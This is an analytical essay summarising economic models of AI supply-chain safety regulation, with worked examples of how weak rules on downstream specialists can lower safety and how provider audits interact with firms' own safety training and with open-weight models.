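Rules meant to help consumers can also strengthen the AI provider. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models one provider that sells its AI to two competing firms, which adapt it and sell to consumers. In the model, policies that make the two firms compete harder on quality always benefit consumers, but they also raise the provider's profits and lower those of the two firms. Policies that increase price competition can move profit from the provider to the firms. The paper does not consider safety.

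### When rules for specialists lower safety

Regulators who can't inspect everyone have to decide whether to put safety rules on the model's creator or on the firms that build products with it. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show how the second choice can go wrong. Their basic model has one creator and one specialist that adapts the creator's model for a particular use:

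1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the creator, the specialist or both.
2. The two companies agree how to split the revenue.
3. The creator makes the model safe up to a level β₀, which costs it β₀².
4. The specialist raises safety to a final level β₁, which costs it (β₁ − β₀)², or gives up, in which case neither company earns anything.
5. The product earns revenue equal to β₁, because customers pay more for a safer product.

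If the companies split the revenue evenly, their profits are

creator: ½β₁ − β₀²

specialist: ½β₁ − (β₁ − β₀)².

Without a rule, each company adds safety until the cost of adding a little more equals its half of the extra revenue. Each company adds 0.25, so the final safety level is 0.50.

If the regulator requires the specialist to reach a safety level of 0.49, slightly less than the product would have reached anyway, the creator can stop working on safety. The specialist must then supply all 0.49 itself, at a cost of about 0.240. Its half of the revenue is 0.245, so it still makes a small profit and continues. The creator collects 0.245 without doing any safety work, up from 0.188, and the product ends up less safe than it would have been without the rule.

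| Minimum level of safety | Creator's contribution | Final safety | Creator's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.40 for the specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1.00 for the specialist | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.50 for the creator, 1.00 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

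With an even split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 that applies only to the specialist lowers safety. A weaker minimum has no effect, because the creator would earn less by stopping. A strict minimum raises safety but leaves the specialist with nothing. When the regulator sets a suitable minimum for both companies, safety doubles and both earn more than they would without rules. Each company wanted the other to do more but could not trust a promise to do so, and the rule makes that promise binding.

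Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule for the specialist will backfire however the companies split the revenue, as long as neither takes all of it. In a version of their model with three specialists, where companies also invest in performance, a rule for the specialists alone lowered safety in two of the three fields, while a rule for the creator alone raised it slightly in all three.

Laufer and colleagues' model doesn't vary the number of creators, so it has no result about concentration. But the creator can stop working on safety only because the specialist's sole alternative is to give up. If a second creator still contributed 0.25 to safety and offered the same split, the specialist would earn 0.188 with the second creator and 0.005 with the first, so it would switch. Competition between creators might prevent the backfiring.

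### When audits of the provider change little

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds no backfiring. Its model also has one provider, but several competing firms, such as travel agencies with chatbots, use the provider's AI. Safety depends on how many examples the provider and the firm collect for safety training. The firms, not the provider, pay for accidents, but the provider can charge more for a safer model. The provider invests in safety, then negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms add their own safety training before they compete for customers.

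Each firm aims for a certain level of safety and makes up whatever the provider hasn't supplied. In Tsoy's notation, a firm collects

k\* = max(0, kₘ − n^ρ)

examples. Here kₘ is the firm's target and n is the number of examples the provider has collected. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1, because general examples are worth less to a travel agency than its own.

In an invented case, the target is 100, ρ is one half, and there are 20 firms. If the provider collects 2,500 examples, each firm gets the equivalent of √2,500 = 50 and collects another 50 itself. If the regulator then audits the provider and requires 6,400, the provider's contribution rises to 80 and each firm cuts its own to 20, so the chatbots are only as safe as before. The requirement makes them safer only if it exceeds 10,000 examples. A rule that requires the firms themselves to reach 120 makes the chatbots safer at once,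 and the provider doesn't cut back.

The audit may still be worthwhile because it saves money. If an example costs a firm ten times as much as it costs the provider, the provider spends 3,900 more in its own units and the 20 firms together save 6,000. The provider wouldn't do this on its own, since it recovers only part of the firms' savings through its fees. Either kind of rule can be too strict, though. Tsoy warns that strict requirements could lead firms to give up the AI or drive the provider out of the market.

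The two models differ mainly in how a firm responds when its supplier does less to make the product safe. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, the specialist adds a fixed amount of safety to whatever it receives, so if the creator does less, the product is less safe unless a rule prevents it. In Tsoy's model, firms make up the shortfall. The provider also negotiates its fee after investing, so it loses money if it cuts back. A recruitment company that can test a summariser for bias and correct it resembles Tsoy's firms. If the fault lies in an underlying AI model that the company can't change, the model by Laufer and colleagues is probably closer.

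Neither model settles whether a concentrated market is easier to oversee. Tsoy argues in an appendix that having several providers would lower their fees without changing how much anyone invests in safety. That seems too quick, because in his formula the provider's return on safety work grows with the number of firms it serves. If two providers shared the 20 firms in the example, each would contribute 25 instead of 50, and the firms would have to collect 75 each. The chatbots would still reach 100, but at a higher cost. On that reading, concentration makes safety cheaper without making the product safer, except where a provider does more than its customers would have aimed for.

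Both models also assume that the regulator can measure safety and enforce its rules perfectly, so they leave out the main practical argument for concentration, that five providers are easier to inspect than 5,000 firms. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks, for which supervising the largest laboratories matters most.

### Models that nobody controls after release

Open-weight models limit what a regulator can achieve by acting on a few companies. A developer chooses training data, safety tests and safeguards before release, and a regulator can influence those choices. After release, the developer can't correct, monitor or withdraw the copies others have downloaded. If it finds a fault, it can publish a better version, but each company running the old one has to notice the new version and switch to it.

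The EU also has less power over open-weight developers. The AI Act requires most general-purpose model providers outside the EU to appoint a representative there, but it exempts open-source developers unless their models are classed as posing systemic risk. Some of the most widely used open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which a European regulator would find hard to inspect.

However, open weights make some kinds of oversight easier. A national authority or a university can test the exact model a company runs, and it doesn't need anyone's permission. A hosted model may change after an auditor tests it and before a recruiter uses it. A developer also can't cut off a government that has downloaded the model, so the government depends less on the developer.

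In Tsoy's model, firms that rely on an open-weight model still collect enough examples to reach their own target, so they are less safe only where a commercial provider would have exceeded that target. That result assumes the firms pay for accidents and know how to prevent them. Many firms with 60 staff don't know how, and some will never hear of a fault in a model they downloaded two years earlier. A regulator that wants to change what those firms do has to reach them one at a time, or persuade the cloud companies that rent them servers to pass on a warning.
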